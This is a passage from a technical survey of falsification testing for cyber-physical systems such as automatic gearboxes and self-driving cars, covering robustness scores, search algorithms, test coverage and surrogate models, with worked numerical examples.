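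When a requirement joins two conditions with "or", its score is the larger of their two margins, so changes in the smaller one can go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues give the example "whenever engine speed is above 4,000 rpm, vehicle speed is above 20", which means that at each moment either the engine speed is at most 4,000 or the vehicle speed is above 20. At 3,000 rpm and 30 kilometres per hour, the margins are 1,000 and 10, so the score for that moment is 1,000. Slowing to 21 kilometres per hour, almost slow enough for a violation, leaves the score unchanged. At 30 kilometres per hour, vehicle speed starts to affect the score only when the engine is within 10 rpm of 4,000. Recording engine speed in revolutions per hour would shrink that gap to a sixth of 1 rpm, making the search harder even though the car is the same.

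Such requirements are common because many industrial specifications require an event to trigger a response. *Constrained Optimization for Falsification and Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) identifies the scale problem as the main obstacle when existing falsification tools search for an input that meets several conditions at once.

Rescaling the signals to similar sizes reduces the mismatch but can make the search worse. In tests of the requirement with limits of 135 and 4,780, Breach, an established falsification tool, did worst when vehicle speed was multiplied by 100, which put both signals in the thousands. It did best when vehicle speed was divided by 10 or 100, which made the mismatch larger. A likely reason is that the vehicle speed limit was easier to break. Shrinking its margin made it the smaller one almost all the time, so the search concentrated on it. Multiplying by 100 turns the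 margin of 35 into 3,500, above the engine's 1,780, so the search follows the engine instead. The right scaling therefore depends on which part of the requirement will fail, which the tester does not know beforehand.

### Scoring one part at a time

At each step, Zhang and colleagues' method picks one part of the requirement and tries to lower only that part's score, so it never has to compare the two margins. When the parts are joined by "and", this is enough, because violating either part violates the whole requirement. When they are joined by "or", both parts have to fail at the same moment, so the method scores the chosen part only at moments when the other part is false.

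To choose between the parts, the method treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts, as in the standard multi-armed bandit problem. The reward for a part is the fraction by which the search has lowered its score since first trying it. If the engine's margin has fallen from 1,000 to 600, the reward is 0.4, and it would still be 0.4 if engine speed were measured in revolutions per hour. The method favours the part with the higher reward but sometimes tries the other one. In the paper's experiments, changing the units made almost no difference, and the method also outperformed Breach on requirements that suffered little from the scale problem. However, it handles only two parts joined by a single "and" or "or" inside an "always".

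ForeSee, a later tool, extends the idea to more deeply nested formulas with a score called QB-robustness (Q for quantitative, B for Boolean). It proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the whole formula and, at each "and" or "or", pick one part, until only one atom is left.
2. Compute the ordinary margin for that atom, and only true or false for every part left out.
3. Run a short search that lowers the resulting score.
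4. Record how far the score fell, and use that record to choose the next path through the formula.

Suppose again that the requirement is for vehicle speed to be above 20 km/h whenever engine speed is above 4,000 rpm, and consider two moments in a run. At one, the car is travelling at 15 km/h with the engine at 2,500 rpm. At the other, it is travelling at 60 km/h with the engine at 3,900 rpm. Standard robustness gives 1,500 and 100, so the run scores 100 and the search concentrates on the faster moment. If ForeSee picks the engine-speed atom, the faster moment no longer counts, because a vehicle speed of 60 km/h already satisfies the requirement. The score is then 1,500, from the slow moment. This score is higher, but it directs the search toward revving the engine while the car is slow, which is what a violation requires.

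The sign of QB-robustness always agrees with the ordinary verdict, whichever path ForeSee picks. Its developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements, running each tool 30 times per requirement for up to 15 minutes a run. ForeSee found counterexamples more often on 25 requirements, and by a large margin on 15 of those. On four requirements, Breach found at most two counterexamples in 30 runs while ForeSee found at least 29. Breach did clearly better on one requirement, in which several parts had to fail together and each was hard to violate. No single part guided the search well, so ForeSee wasted the time it spent choosing among them.

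Both methods need violations of the individual parts to be reasonably easy to find. For example, if the vehicle never drops to 20 kilometres per hour or below after the start, hardly any of the run can be used to score the engine.

### Other ways of combining margins

Another approach keeps all the parts in the score but replaces the minimum. Valued Booleans pair each true or false with a number for how severely it holds or fails, and they let the tester choose how to combine these numbers. In the additive version that Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested, two parts with positive margins r₁ and r₂ combine under "and" to give

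```
1 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)
```

The rule adds the margins if both are negative and takes the smaller one if their signs differ. "Always" works like "and" applied across all the time steps, so every moment contributes instead of only the worst one.

For the car at 100 kilometres per hour and 3,000 rpm, the margins of 35 and 1,780 combine to 34.3. At 4,700 rpm the score falls to 24.3, whereas the minimum would stay at 35 and give the search no signal. But the size of the drop still depends on the units. With engine speed in revolutions per hour, the score would fall only from 35.0 to 34.7. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about addition and multiplication, and doubt that any fixed operation would remove the scale problem.

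The test results are correspondingly mixed. The table shows some of the larger differences that Lidén Eddeland and colleagues found. Each figure is the share of 50 runs that produced a counterexample.

| Requirement | Search algorithm | Standard | Additive | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Simulated annealing | 52% | 72% | 0% |
| Stay in fourth gear after shifting | CMA-ES | 38% | 76% | 38% |
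| Neural-network controller settles | Nelder–Mead | 56% | 26% | 14% |
| Gaps between five cars (CC3) | Simulated annealing | 92% | 48% | 68% |
| Gaps between five cars (CC5) | SNOBFIT | 10% | 28% | 54% |

On the last requirement, the pass/fail score did much better than the two scores that use margins, so margins seem to have led the search away from failures. Across all the tests, though, pass/fail was the worst of the three scores. Neither standard nor additive robustness was best in every case, so a tester with enough computing time has good reason to try both.

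All of these scores ignore timing within a window. If an airbag must inflate within 30 milliseconds, a run in which it inflates after 29 can score the same as one in which it inflates after 5. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) addresses this with time-averaged versions of "always" and "eventually". In *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lidén Eddeland (2022) reports that these versions work better than the standard score for certain systems and requirements. He also describes a score based on edit distance, which measures distance in both time and value. Testers can also avoid a single combined number by treating some parts of a requirement as constraints on the search or by ranking whole requirements by priority.

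### Scoring each moment by its contribution

Some search methods choose the input step by step during the run, so they need feedback before it ends. Standard robustness provides this poorly because it is the smallest margin so far, which can't rise again once it has fallen. Suppose that on AT1, where the speed limit is 120, the speed reaches 100, falls to 60 and climbs back to 90. The score stays at 20 after the first peak, so it does not distinguish braking from accelerating.

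Causation-based scores instead measure how much the system's behaviour at the current moment contributes to a violation. For a simple requirement like AT1, the score is roughly 120 minus the current speed, which gives 20, then 60, then 30. CRLFal, one of the tools that Khandait and colleagues describe, uses such a score as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. The program chooses an input, the simulator produces the next part of the trace, and a causation monitor scores it. The richer feedback plausibly helps in long runs, but scores for requirements about gears stay flat because the current moment has no margin either.

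An engineer can also write part of the score by hand. The tool ATheNA takes a weighted average of standard robustness and a manual score. For AT1, robustness has a weight of 0.4, and the manual score favours high throttle in the first 17 seconds and little braking in the first 25. For the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, robustness has a weight of zero, which fits the evidence that it carries no information there. But ATheNA's developers wrote the manual scores by reverse-engineering each model, so these scores depend on a good deal of knowledge about where the failures are and would help less with a fault that nobody suspects.

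### When the requirement is wrong

A search lowers whatever score the tester supplies, even if that score is a poor measure of danger. The pedestrian requirement, for example, uses the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, who is treated here as a point. If the car stops just as its front bumper touches the pedestrian, the distance is 2.1 metres and the robustness is −0.4. If the car drives past with a metre to spare at the side, the distance is 1.95 metres and the robustness is −0.55. The close pass therefore counts as a worse failure than the collision.

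Fremont and colleagues drew their tests uniformly, so this did not affect which ones they ran. A guided search using the same formula would tend to collect close passes at the side and might stop at the first one. Measuring the gap between the outlines of the car and the pedestrian would rank the two cases correctly.

Missing limits on the inputs cause similar trouble. In the automatic-gearbox model, Khandait and colleagues allow the throttle and brake to be active together. ATheNA's manual score for the first-gear requirement relies on this, steering the first three throttle points towards 35%, 0% and 50% while pushing the brake as high as possible. Any counterexample found this way violates the formula, but a driver would rarely press both pedals like that. Whether the violation matters depends on what the developer promised about the gearbox.

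A requirement can also be too easy to satisfy. The near miss on AT1 exceeds a speed of 120 shortly after the 20-second window closes, which is a failure if the developer wanted a speed limit for the whole run. The rule about vehicle speed when the engine is above 4,000 rpm holds in any run where the engine stays at 1,000, with a robustness of at least 3,000. The robustness is this high only because the engine never went above 4,000 rpm, so the run provides no evidence about what the car does when that happens. A requirement to keep a minimum distance from other cars favours a system like TCP, the CARLA competitor that crashed least largely because it kept stopping. A deadline for reaching the destination would expose this.

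Lidén Eddeland says formal specifications are difficult to write and lists tools that help, including graphical editors, templates and programs that detect faulty formulas. Inspecting counterexamples also helps when a requirement is too strict, because the search soon returns harmless runs and the tester can correct the formula. But a requirement that is too lax lets dangerous runs pass with positive scores that look the same as those of a safe system.

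## Searching for a counterexample

Falsification tools share a simple loop. A search rule proposes a concrete scenario, the simulator runs it, and the monitor computes the robustness of the trace, which the rule uses to choose the next scenario. The loop ends when robustness falls below zero or the simulation budget runs out. A developer who wants the worst failure, not just the first, can let it continue. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python toolbox that offers both modes.

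The methods below differ mainly in the search rule. Each rule uses only the results of earlier simulations and must divide the remaining budget between small variations on the best scenario so far (exploitation) and unfamiliar parts of the space (exploration).

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps one current scenario, x, and repeatedly proposes a nearby one, x′. If x′ has lower robustness, it becomes the current scenario. If its robustness is higher, it may still replace x, with probability

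```
exp(−β (f(x′) − f(x)))
```

where f is the robustness and β controls how strict the rule is. Suppose the current score is 5 metres and the proposal scores 6. The search accepts this worse scenario 90% of the time if β is 0.1, 37% if β is 1, and less than 1% if β is 5. These uphill steps let the search climb out of a low point that isn't below zero.

Abbas and colleagues adjust β during the search so that it accepts about as many proposals as it rejects. To keep proposals within the allowed ranges, they pick a random direction, find how far the scenario can move that way before it breaks a limit, and choose a point within that distance. They tried this on an automatic-gearbox model with seven throttle control points. A violation required the car to exceed both 120 kilometres per hour and 4,500 revolutions per minute, and the search found one in 41 simulations.

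Abbas and colleagues prove that, in the long run, simulated annealing with a fixed β visits low-scoring scenarios exponentially more often than high-scoring ones, but this usually takes far more simulations than any budget allows. In practice, the method needs small changes in the scenario to cause small changes in the score, and no barrier of high scores between the starting point and the failure. With β at 1, the chance of accepting a step that raises the score by 10 is about 1 in 22,000. Where the score is constant, the search accepts every proposal and wanders at random.

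### The cross-entropy method, worked through

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over scenarios. In each round it draws a batch of scenarios, simulates them, and refits the distribution to the few with the lowest robustness. The version in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines normal distributions with piecewise-uniform ones, which divide a parameter's range into buckets and give each bucket its own probability.

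Take the car that cuts in, with only two parameters open: the trigger distance (8 to 20 metres between the centres of the cars) and the other car's speed (3 to 8 metres per second). A short formula can stand in for the simulator. Suppose both cars are 4.5 metres long and the other car blocks the lane as soon as it starts to cross. The ego vehicle, travelling at 10 metres per second, reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared until the speeds match. If c is the closing speed, which is 10 minus the other car's speed, the smallest gap between the bumpers is

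```
gap = distance − 4.5 − 0.3c − c²/16
```

The requirement is that the gap stays above zero, so the gap is also the robustness. Only scenarios in which a slow car cuts in at close range violate the requirement, and they make up 2.1% of the space.

In this example, the search divides each range into four equal buckets, each with an initial probability of 25%, and runs eight tests per round. After each round, it takes the four tests with the lowest robustness and computes the share that fell in each bucket. A bucket's new probability is the average of that share and its old probability. The table shows two rounds of one possible search. Each round is sorted from lowest to highest robustness, so its first four rows determine the update.

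| Round 1: distance | Speed | Robustness | Round 2: distance | Speed | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 9.5 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 13.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 16.6 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 15.1 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 18.2 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| 19.0 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 18.5 | 7.2 | 12.7 |

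In round 1, two of the best four distances are between 8 and 11 metres and two are between 11 and 14. The probability of each of those buckets rises to 37.5%, and that of each of the other two falls to 12.5%. The four speeds are in four different buckets, so the speed probabilities stay at 25%. In round 2, three of the best four distances are in the closest bucket, so its probability rises to 56%. Two of the speeds are in the slowest bucket, so its probability rises to 37.5%.

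The chance that a single test violates the requirement rises from 2.1% at the start to 3.1% after the first update and 6.9% after the second. A third round of eight tests therefore has a 44% chance of containing a counterexample, compared with 15% for eight uniform draws. If the fourth test of that round has a distance of 8.6 metres and a speed of 3.5 metres per second, the gap is −0.49 and the search stops after 20 simulations.

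The method works here because the harmless tests with low scores lie next to the failures. If they lay somewhere else, the same updates would lead the search away from the failures. If none of the best four tests come from a bucket for three rounds, its probability drops from 25% to about 3%, even if it contains the only failures. This version also updates each parameter separately, so the buckets could not represent a pattern in which the system fails only when distance and speed are both low or both high. Half the tests would then go to harmless combinations of one low and one high value.

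### CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) can adapt its search to how parameters jointly affect the score. It draws each batch of scenarios from a multivariate normal distribution, so they form an elliptical cloud. It then moves the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the better scenarios. With equal weights, the best four tests of round 1 would put the centre at 11.3 metres and 5.55 metres per second. CMA-ES also stretches the cloud in directions that have recently lowered the score. It enlarges the whole cloud when successive moves point the same way and shrinks it when they cancel out.

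Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, measuring robustness in centimetres instead of metres doesn't affect the search. However, the ranking has to guide the search towards a failure. Where robustness is flat, the ranking is arbitrary and the cloud of samples drifts. This fits the results of CMA-ES on the gearbox requirements, where using robustness worked no better than using only pass or fail. A single cloud also tends to settle in one region of low robustness when there are several.

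Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model, often a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts the robustness of any untested scenario, with an uncertainty. After each simulation, the method updates the model and chooses the next scenario by a rule such as picking the one with the lowest plausible robustness. Suppose the model predicts a robustness of 2.0 for one scenario with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 3.0 for another with an uncertainty of 1.0. Subtracting twice the uncertainty gives 1.6 and 1.0, so the method tests the second scenario, although its predicted robustness is higher.

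This careful choice is useful when each simulation takes a lot of computation, and the method also works with simulators whose results vary slightly between runs. But a standard Gaussian process assumes that nearby scenarios have similar scores. The emergency brake that switches off when a pedestrian stands a few centimetres further to the side violates that assumption. According to Corso and colleagues, Gaussian processes also scale poorly to many parameters and many samples. One remedy they describe uses a global model to pick promising regions and a separate local model to search within each.

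### Choosing the input step by step

All the rules so far fix the whole scenario before the run starts. Monte Carlo tree search instead builds the input as a sequence of choices. If a throttle signal has five control points and each can be low, medium or high, the tree has three branches at the first point, nine at the second and 243 at the fifth. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Follow the tree from the start, favouring branches that have led to low robustness or that the search has rarely tried.
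2. Add a new branch at the end of that path.
3. Fill in the remaining control points, for example at random, and simulate the complete input.
4. Record the result on every branch along the path.

*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) uses a search tree to choose coarse ranges and a numerical search to choose exact values within them. The tree helps if the final score can be partly predicted from the first few choices. If a failure requires one exact combination of all five choices, the early branches score about the same and give the search little guidance.

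Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which chooses the next disturbance from the current state of the simulation. In the common method of Q-learning, the program stores an estimate Q(s, x) of the total future reward from taking action x in state s. After each step it receives a reward r, observes the new state s′ and updates the estimate:

```
Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, x′) − Q(s, x)]
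```

The maximum is over the next actions x′, α sets the size of the update, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to store the estimates. The policy can react to the system under test. Corso and colleagues note that it can handle long runs and random environments, but warn that training can be brittle and take many simulations.

*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bases its reward on robustness, ρ, with −exp(−ρ) as the quantity to minimise. A robustness of 5 gives −0.007, a robustness of 1 gives −0.37 and a robustness of −1 gives −2.7. The function therefore distinguishes clearly between runs close to a violation but is almost flat further away.

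If the other cars are rewarded only for danger, they can also learn to ram the ego vehicle. Rahmani and colleagues see balancing criticality against physical plausibility as the central challenge of this kind of search. Adaptive stress testing, a related method, adds a reward for likely disturbances.

### VerifAI's samplers

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VerifAI*, divide the toolkit's samplers into active ones, which use earlier results, and passive ones, which ignore them. The active samplers in the original toolkit are cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. The passive samplers include uniform random sampling, the Halton sequence and simulated annealing. Classing simulated annealing as passive is odd, because the acceptance rule of Abbas and colleagues depends on the score of every test.

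The Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills the space more evenly than random draws. For the first parameter it uses the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, and for the second 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on. In the cut-in example, the first three tests would have distances of 14, 11 and 17 metres and speeds of 4.7, 6.3 and 3.6 metres per second. Even coverage needs no assumption about robustness, but the number of points needed grows quickly with the number of parameters.

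A tester who uses Scenic has to mark the parameters that VerifAI may control. Chang and colleagues do this in their programs by giving them the type `VerifaiRange`. If a parameter has an ordinary `Range` instead, as in the cut-in program, Scenic samples its value without using earlier results.

### The bandit sampler

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a sampler that explores more than cross-entropy does. It treats the buckets of each parameter as slot machines, as in the multi-armed bandit problem. It first tries every bucket once. From then on, it computes a value for each bucket j of a parameter before every test:

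```
Q_j = μ_j + √( (2 / T_j) · ln t )
```

Here T_j is the number of earlier tests that used the bucket, t is the number of the current test, and μ_j is the share of the bucket's tests that produced counterexamples. For each parameter, the sampler picks the bucket with the highest Q, breaking ties at random, and draws a value uniformly from it. After the simulation, it updates the counts. The square-root term is large for buckets with few tests, so the sampler eventually returns to neglected buckets.

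Suppose that at test 100 bucket A has produced 10 counterexamples in 40 tests and bucket B has produced none in 5. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so A's value is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73 and B's is 0 + 1.36 = 1.36. The sampler therefore chooses B over A, and B's value falls below A's only after 13 more tests in B without a counterexample.

The published text and the listed steps disagree in two places. In the text, the algorithm minimises Q, but the steps take the maximum, and only the maximum makes sense. The text also defines μ_j as a proportion, but the steps add up raw counts. With raw counts, A's value would be 10.48 and B's 1.36, and the sampler would almost stop exploring, which would defeat its purpose.

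As described, the sampler records only which requirements a run violated and ignores the margins, so a misleading robustness landscape cannot affect its search. But every μ_j is zero until the first violation, and until then the sampler spreads its tests evenly over the buckets. It is therefore better suited to finding more failures, or worse ones, than to finding the first. Like the cross-entropy sampler, it has difficulty with combinations of parameter values, because it chooses the bucket for each parameter separately.

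### Ranking several requirements

A car has to satisfy many requirements at once, and some matter more than others. A rulebook is a directed graph in which each node is a requirement and each arrow runs from a more important requirement to a less important one. Some pairs may have no ranking.

Viswanadha and colleagues use the rulebook to decide which of two counterexamples is worse. Run A is at least as bad as run B if, for every requirement on which B scores lower, A scores lower on a more important one. Suppose the car hits a pedestrian in A and crosses a solid line in B. If the rulebook ranks collisions above lane markings, A is worse. If it ranks neither above the other, the runs are not comparable, and the sampler keeps both. When a new run is worse than a stored one, the sampler discards the stored run and its bucket counts. This lets the sampler progress from runs that violate one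 requirement to runs that violate several.

They tested this at a four-way intersection in CARLA. Five other cars started at random positions, drove towards the intersection and either went straight or turned. There were five requirements, one for each of these cars, that the centre of the ego vehicle stay at least 5 metres from the centre of that car. The table shows how many of the five requirements the search found a violation for, running either one simulation at a time or five in parallel.

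| Rulebook | One at a time | Five in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 3 | 4 |
| Partial ranking | 4 | 5 |
| Complete ranking | 4 | 5 |

They also joined the five requirements with "or", so that the combined requirement failed only if all five did. The cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample to it. This is understandable, because bringing four cars dangerously close does not change the combined score while the fifth is far away.

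The evidence that rankings help is weaker. It comes from one scenario, each difference is a single requirement, and the paper does not report how much results varied over repeated runs. The requirement is also strict for an intersection, since two cars waiting side by side in 3.5-metre-wide lanes would violate it.

Chang and colleagues use a rulebook to give each run a single error value. Each requirement has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of less important requirements, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the requirements the run violates. In their example, four requirements have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that violates the first and one of the last two has an error value of 9. Violating only the first gives 8, which is still worse than the 6 for violating the other three.

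### When the search keeps finding the same failure

A search that follows low scores tends to keep finding failures similar to its first. If the cross-entropy example continued past its first counterexample, nearly all later tests would be close cut-ins by slow cars. Suppose the system also failed when a fast car cut in 19 metres ahead, because of an unrelated fault in its tracking software. By then, the search would rarely test that situation. Variations of one crash help a developer diagnose the fault behind it, but finding other faults requires more varied tests.

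A search can measure how much of the space the tests have covered and steer towards the gaps. One measure is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test. Another is star discrepancy, which compares the share of tests in a box with the box's share of the volume. If 40% of the tests lie in a box that takes up 10% of the volume, the discrepancy for that box is 0.3. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference over all boxes that share one fixed corner of the space, and coverage is 1 minus that value.

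Rapidly exploring random trees, a technique from robot path planning, apply this idea to the states a system passes through during a run. The tree begins with the initial state and grows as follows:

1. Pick a target state at random, such as a particular combination of speeds and positions.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. Restart the simulator from that state and run it briefly with an input chosen to move towards the target.
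4. Add the state it reaches to the tree.

Most random targets fall in large unexplored regions, so the tree grows towards them. The method does not need robustness, but it does need a sensible measure of distance between states and a simulator that can restart from a saved state or replay the run up to that point. If the system can reach only a small part of the state space, most targets are unreachable and the method repeatedly attempts to extend the tree from its edges.

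In *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, Dreossi, Dang and colleagues present Rrt-Rex, a tool that combines coverage with robustness. It uses star discrepancy to choose targets in poorly covered regions, then looks at the states nearest the target and extends the one whose run so far has the lowest estimated robustness. They compared Rrt-Rex with S-TaLiRo, an established tool that uses robustness to guide complete simulations.

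The first system is a counter that goes up by one each second if the input is positive and down by one if it is negative. The requirement is that it stays below a limit. Both tools drove the counter to a limit of 20 within 50 seconds. With a limit of 150 and 500 seconds to reach it, only Rrt-Rex succeeded. This takes at least 325 positive inputs out of 500, which happens in fewer than one in ten billion random sequences. Rrt-Rex can extend runs in which the counter is already high, so it does not have to find the whole sequence at once.

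The results differed on other models. In an engine model, Rrt-Rex found violations of two limits on the air-fuel ratio that applied for most of the run, while S-TaLiRo found none in ten attempts of 5,000 simulations each. For a third requirement, which applied only at the 50-second mark, S-TaLiRo found a violation after 10 simulations on average. Rrt-Rex never found one, because unfinished runs gave little information about the score at that moment. S-TaLiRo was also faster on a diesel-engine model with a harder limit, because robustness guided it directly to the failure and Rrt-Rex's extra exploration only added time.

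Both tools failed to find a counterexample in a model that misbehaves only when eight inputs each fall within a specific tenth of their range. A random set of inputs has a 1 in 100 million chance of meeting that condition. The score did not indicate when inputs were getting closer to meeting it, and neither exploration nor exploitation could compensate for that.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) also treats falsification as path planning with partial simulations. This approach outperformed the alternatives in the paper's experiments on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller.

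### Particles that repel each other

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, seek variety in the starting positions of other road users. Their tool, PToP, begins with adaptive random testing, which generates random candidate scenarios and picks the one furthest from its nearest earlier test. It then refines that scenario with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a method that moves a group of points, called particles, towards promising regions while keeping them apart.

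Each particle is one road user's position and heading relative to the ego vehicle. A small neural network, trained on the simulations so far, estimates how hazardous each position is. PToP takes the road users with the highest estimates, usually five, and moves each particle xᵢ in the direction

```
φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) · τ · gⱼ + β · ∇ₓⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]
```

N is the number of particles, and gⱼ is the direction in which the estimated hazard rises fastest at particle j. The function k is close to 1 for neighbouring particles and close to 0 for distant ones, so each particle follows its own slope and those of its neighbours. The second term pushes neighbours apart. τ and β set the strength of the attraction and the repulsion. When τ was 5 instead of the usual 1, the particles collapsed into a single group and cars were unrealistically stacked together.

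After this step, a second program controls the road users during the simulation. In the main experiments it was based on KING, a method that uses the slope of the hazard estimate to steer them towards danger. Liang and colleagues compared PToP with KING started from random positions and with MOSAT and GARL, two methods based on genetic algorithms, which combine and randomly alter the scenarios that scored best. They tested Apollo 8.0 in CARLA with 20 other road users. They ran 400 tests per map with each method and repeated the whole experiment four times. The table gives the percentage of tests with a violation, which could be a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light or stopping for over 15 seconds without cause.

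| Map | PToP | PToP without adaptive random testing | KING | MOSAT | GARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact town | 23.1 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| Highway | 18.3 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| Rural | 30.1 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| City | 19.8 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.9 |

The paper's reported improvement of up to 27.68% is relative and corresponds to a rise in the violation rate from 18.1% to 23.1%. Against KING, which differs from PToP only in the starting positions, the gain is 2 to 4 percentage points. Four of the twelve comparisons of violation rates are not statistically significant. The evidence on variety is stronger, as all twelve differences were significant. The average distance between violating scenarios was about 0.32 for PToP and 0.28 to 0.30 for the other methods, out of a maximum of 1.

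SVGD's contribution is less clear. Without adaptive random testing, PToP found violations about as often as KING did from random starts, and the distance between violating scenarios fell to about the same level as for the other methods. The drop in distance makes sense because the particles are road users within one scenario, so their repulsion spreads the cars around the ego vehicle but does not directly make one scenario different from the next. SVGD seemed to help place dangerous cars in more parts of the map, since coverage on three of the four maps stayed well above KING's. Liang and colleagues did not test adaptive random testing without SVGD, so it is unclear how much of the gain in violations adaptive random testing could have produced alone.

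Distance between scenarios is also an imperfect measure of variety, because crashes on opposite sides of the map may come from the same fault in the braking software, and nearly identical scenarios may expose different faults. To count distinct faults, someone has to work out why each run failed. Liang and colleagues did this by hand for selected cases, including a cyclist who merged into the car's lane and a blocked road where the car stayed put even though the next lane was free.

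## Using learned models to save simulations

The search methods described so far can use hundreds of simulations, which is a problem when each one is slow. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes an industrial satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of operation. At that speed, 300 tests would take more than 17 days.

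Learned models can reduce the number of simulations in two ways. A surrogate model can replace the simulator for most of the search, so that the slow simulator checks only the most promising candidates. A language model can also generate tests, using what it learned about cars or aircraft in training.

### Searching a cheap copy

ARIsTEO, the tool that Menghi and colleagues developed, works as follows:

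1. Fit: simulate one input on the real model, and fit a surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs.
2. Search: run an ordinary falsification search on the surrogate until an input violates the requirement.
3. Check: simulate that input on the real model. If it violates the requirement there too, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
4. Refit: if it does not, the counterexample was spurious. Add the new run to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

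One run is enough to start because the surrogate learns from every moment of it. A 24-hour satellite run, sampled about 32 times per second, provides roughly 2.8 million data points. One of the simplest surrogates, called ARX, computes each output from earlier outputs and inputs. With the settings that ARIsTEO's developers used in the 2026 falsification competition, a model with one input u and one output y has the form

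```
y(t) = a₁ y(t−1) + a₂ y(t−2) + b₁ u(t−2) + b₂ u(t−3)
```

where t counts samples. The fitting procedure chooses the four coefficients that make the predicted outputs match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

The gearbox requirement AT1 limits the car's speed to 120 for 20 seconds. Suppose the first run holds the throttle at 50% and the car reaches 70. An ARX surrogate is linear, so for a car that starts from rest it predicts speeds in proportion to the throttle. It predicts 126 at 90% throttle, which would violate the requirement, but suppose the real model reaches only 113. Refitting the surrogate to both runs lowers its prediction for full throttle from 140 to about 129. That is still above the limit, so the search may try full throttle next, where the real model does reach 120.2. ARIsTEO has then found a counterexample in three simulations of the real model, although the surrogate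 was never accurate.

The loop resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique from formal verification. A model checker examines a simplified model of the system, and each spurious counterexample shows where that model needs more detail. The simplified model normally allows every behaviour of the real system plus some extra ones, so if it has no counterexample, neither does the real system. ARIsTEO's surrogate doesn't provide this guarantee because it is a numerical fit, which can miss real failures as well as predict false ones. Step 3 exposes the false ones, but the loop doesn't check inputs that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe.

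Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which searches the real model directly. Repeating the comparison on the satellite would have taken about 50 years, so they used five fast models and limited the number of simulations to imitate a slow model. They allowed ARIsTEO 5 to 15 rounds and S-TaLiRo 7 to 19 simulations. On an automatic-gearbox model, ARIsTEO found a violation in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the limit, and S-TaLiRo in 4% to 13%. On two heating models, both tools usually failed. The paper's main result, that ARIsTEO found 24% more violations, is a difference in percentage points between about 24% of runs for S-TaLiRo and 48% for ARIsTEO.

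On the satellite itself, ARIsTEO found a violation of each of three requirements in about four hours. S-TaLiRo found none for the two stricter requirements in the same time, but that allows only two or three simulations, so the result is weak evidence against S-TaLiRo. ARIsTEO's advantage may also depend on a small simulation budget. Khandait and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, which allowed 1,500 simulations per run, ARIsTEO found no counterexample to AT1 in ten runs.

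### Trees, automata and linear models

Other tools use surrogates whose structure makes failures easier to locate. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, present FlexiFal, which can use a decision tree. FlexiFal simulates a set of random inputs and builds a tree that splits them by conditions such as "trigger distance is at most 9.5 metres". Each leaf predicts the average robustness of the runs that reach it. FlexiFal picks a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if there is none, and simulates random inputs that meet the conditions on the path to that leaf. If too few of them fail, it adds the results to the data and rebuilds the tree.

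In the simplified cut-in example from the previous section, 2.1% of all scenarios violated the requirement. A tree leaf covering distances up to 9.5 metres and speeds up to 4.5 metres per second would have an average robustness of about −0.1, and about 55% of random scenarios inside it would be counterexamples. Once the tree has isolated such a region, finding more counterexamples takes few simulations. On an aircraft model, FlexiFal needed 400 simulations to find one counterexample and 500 to find 50.

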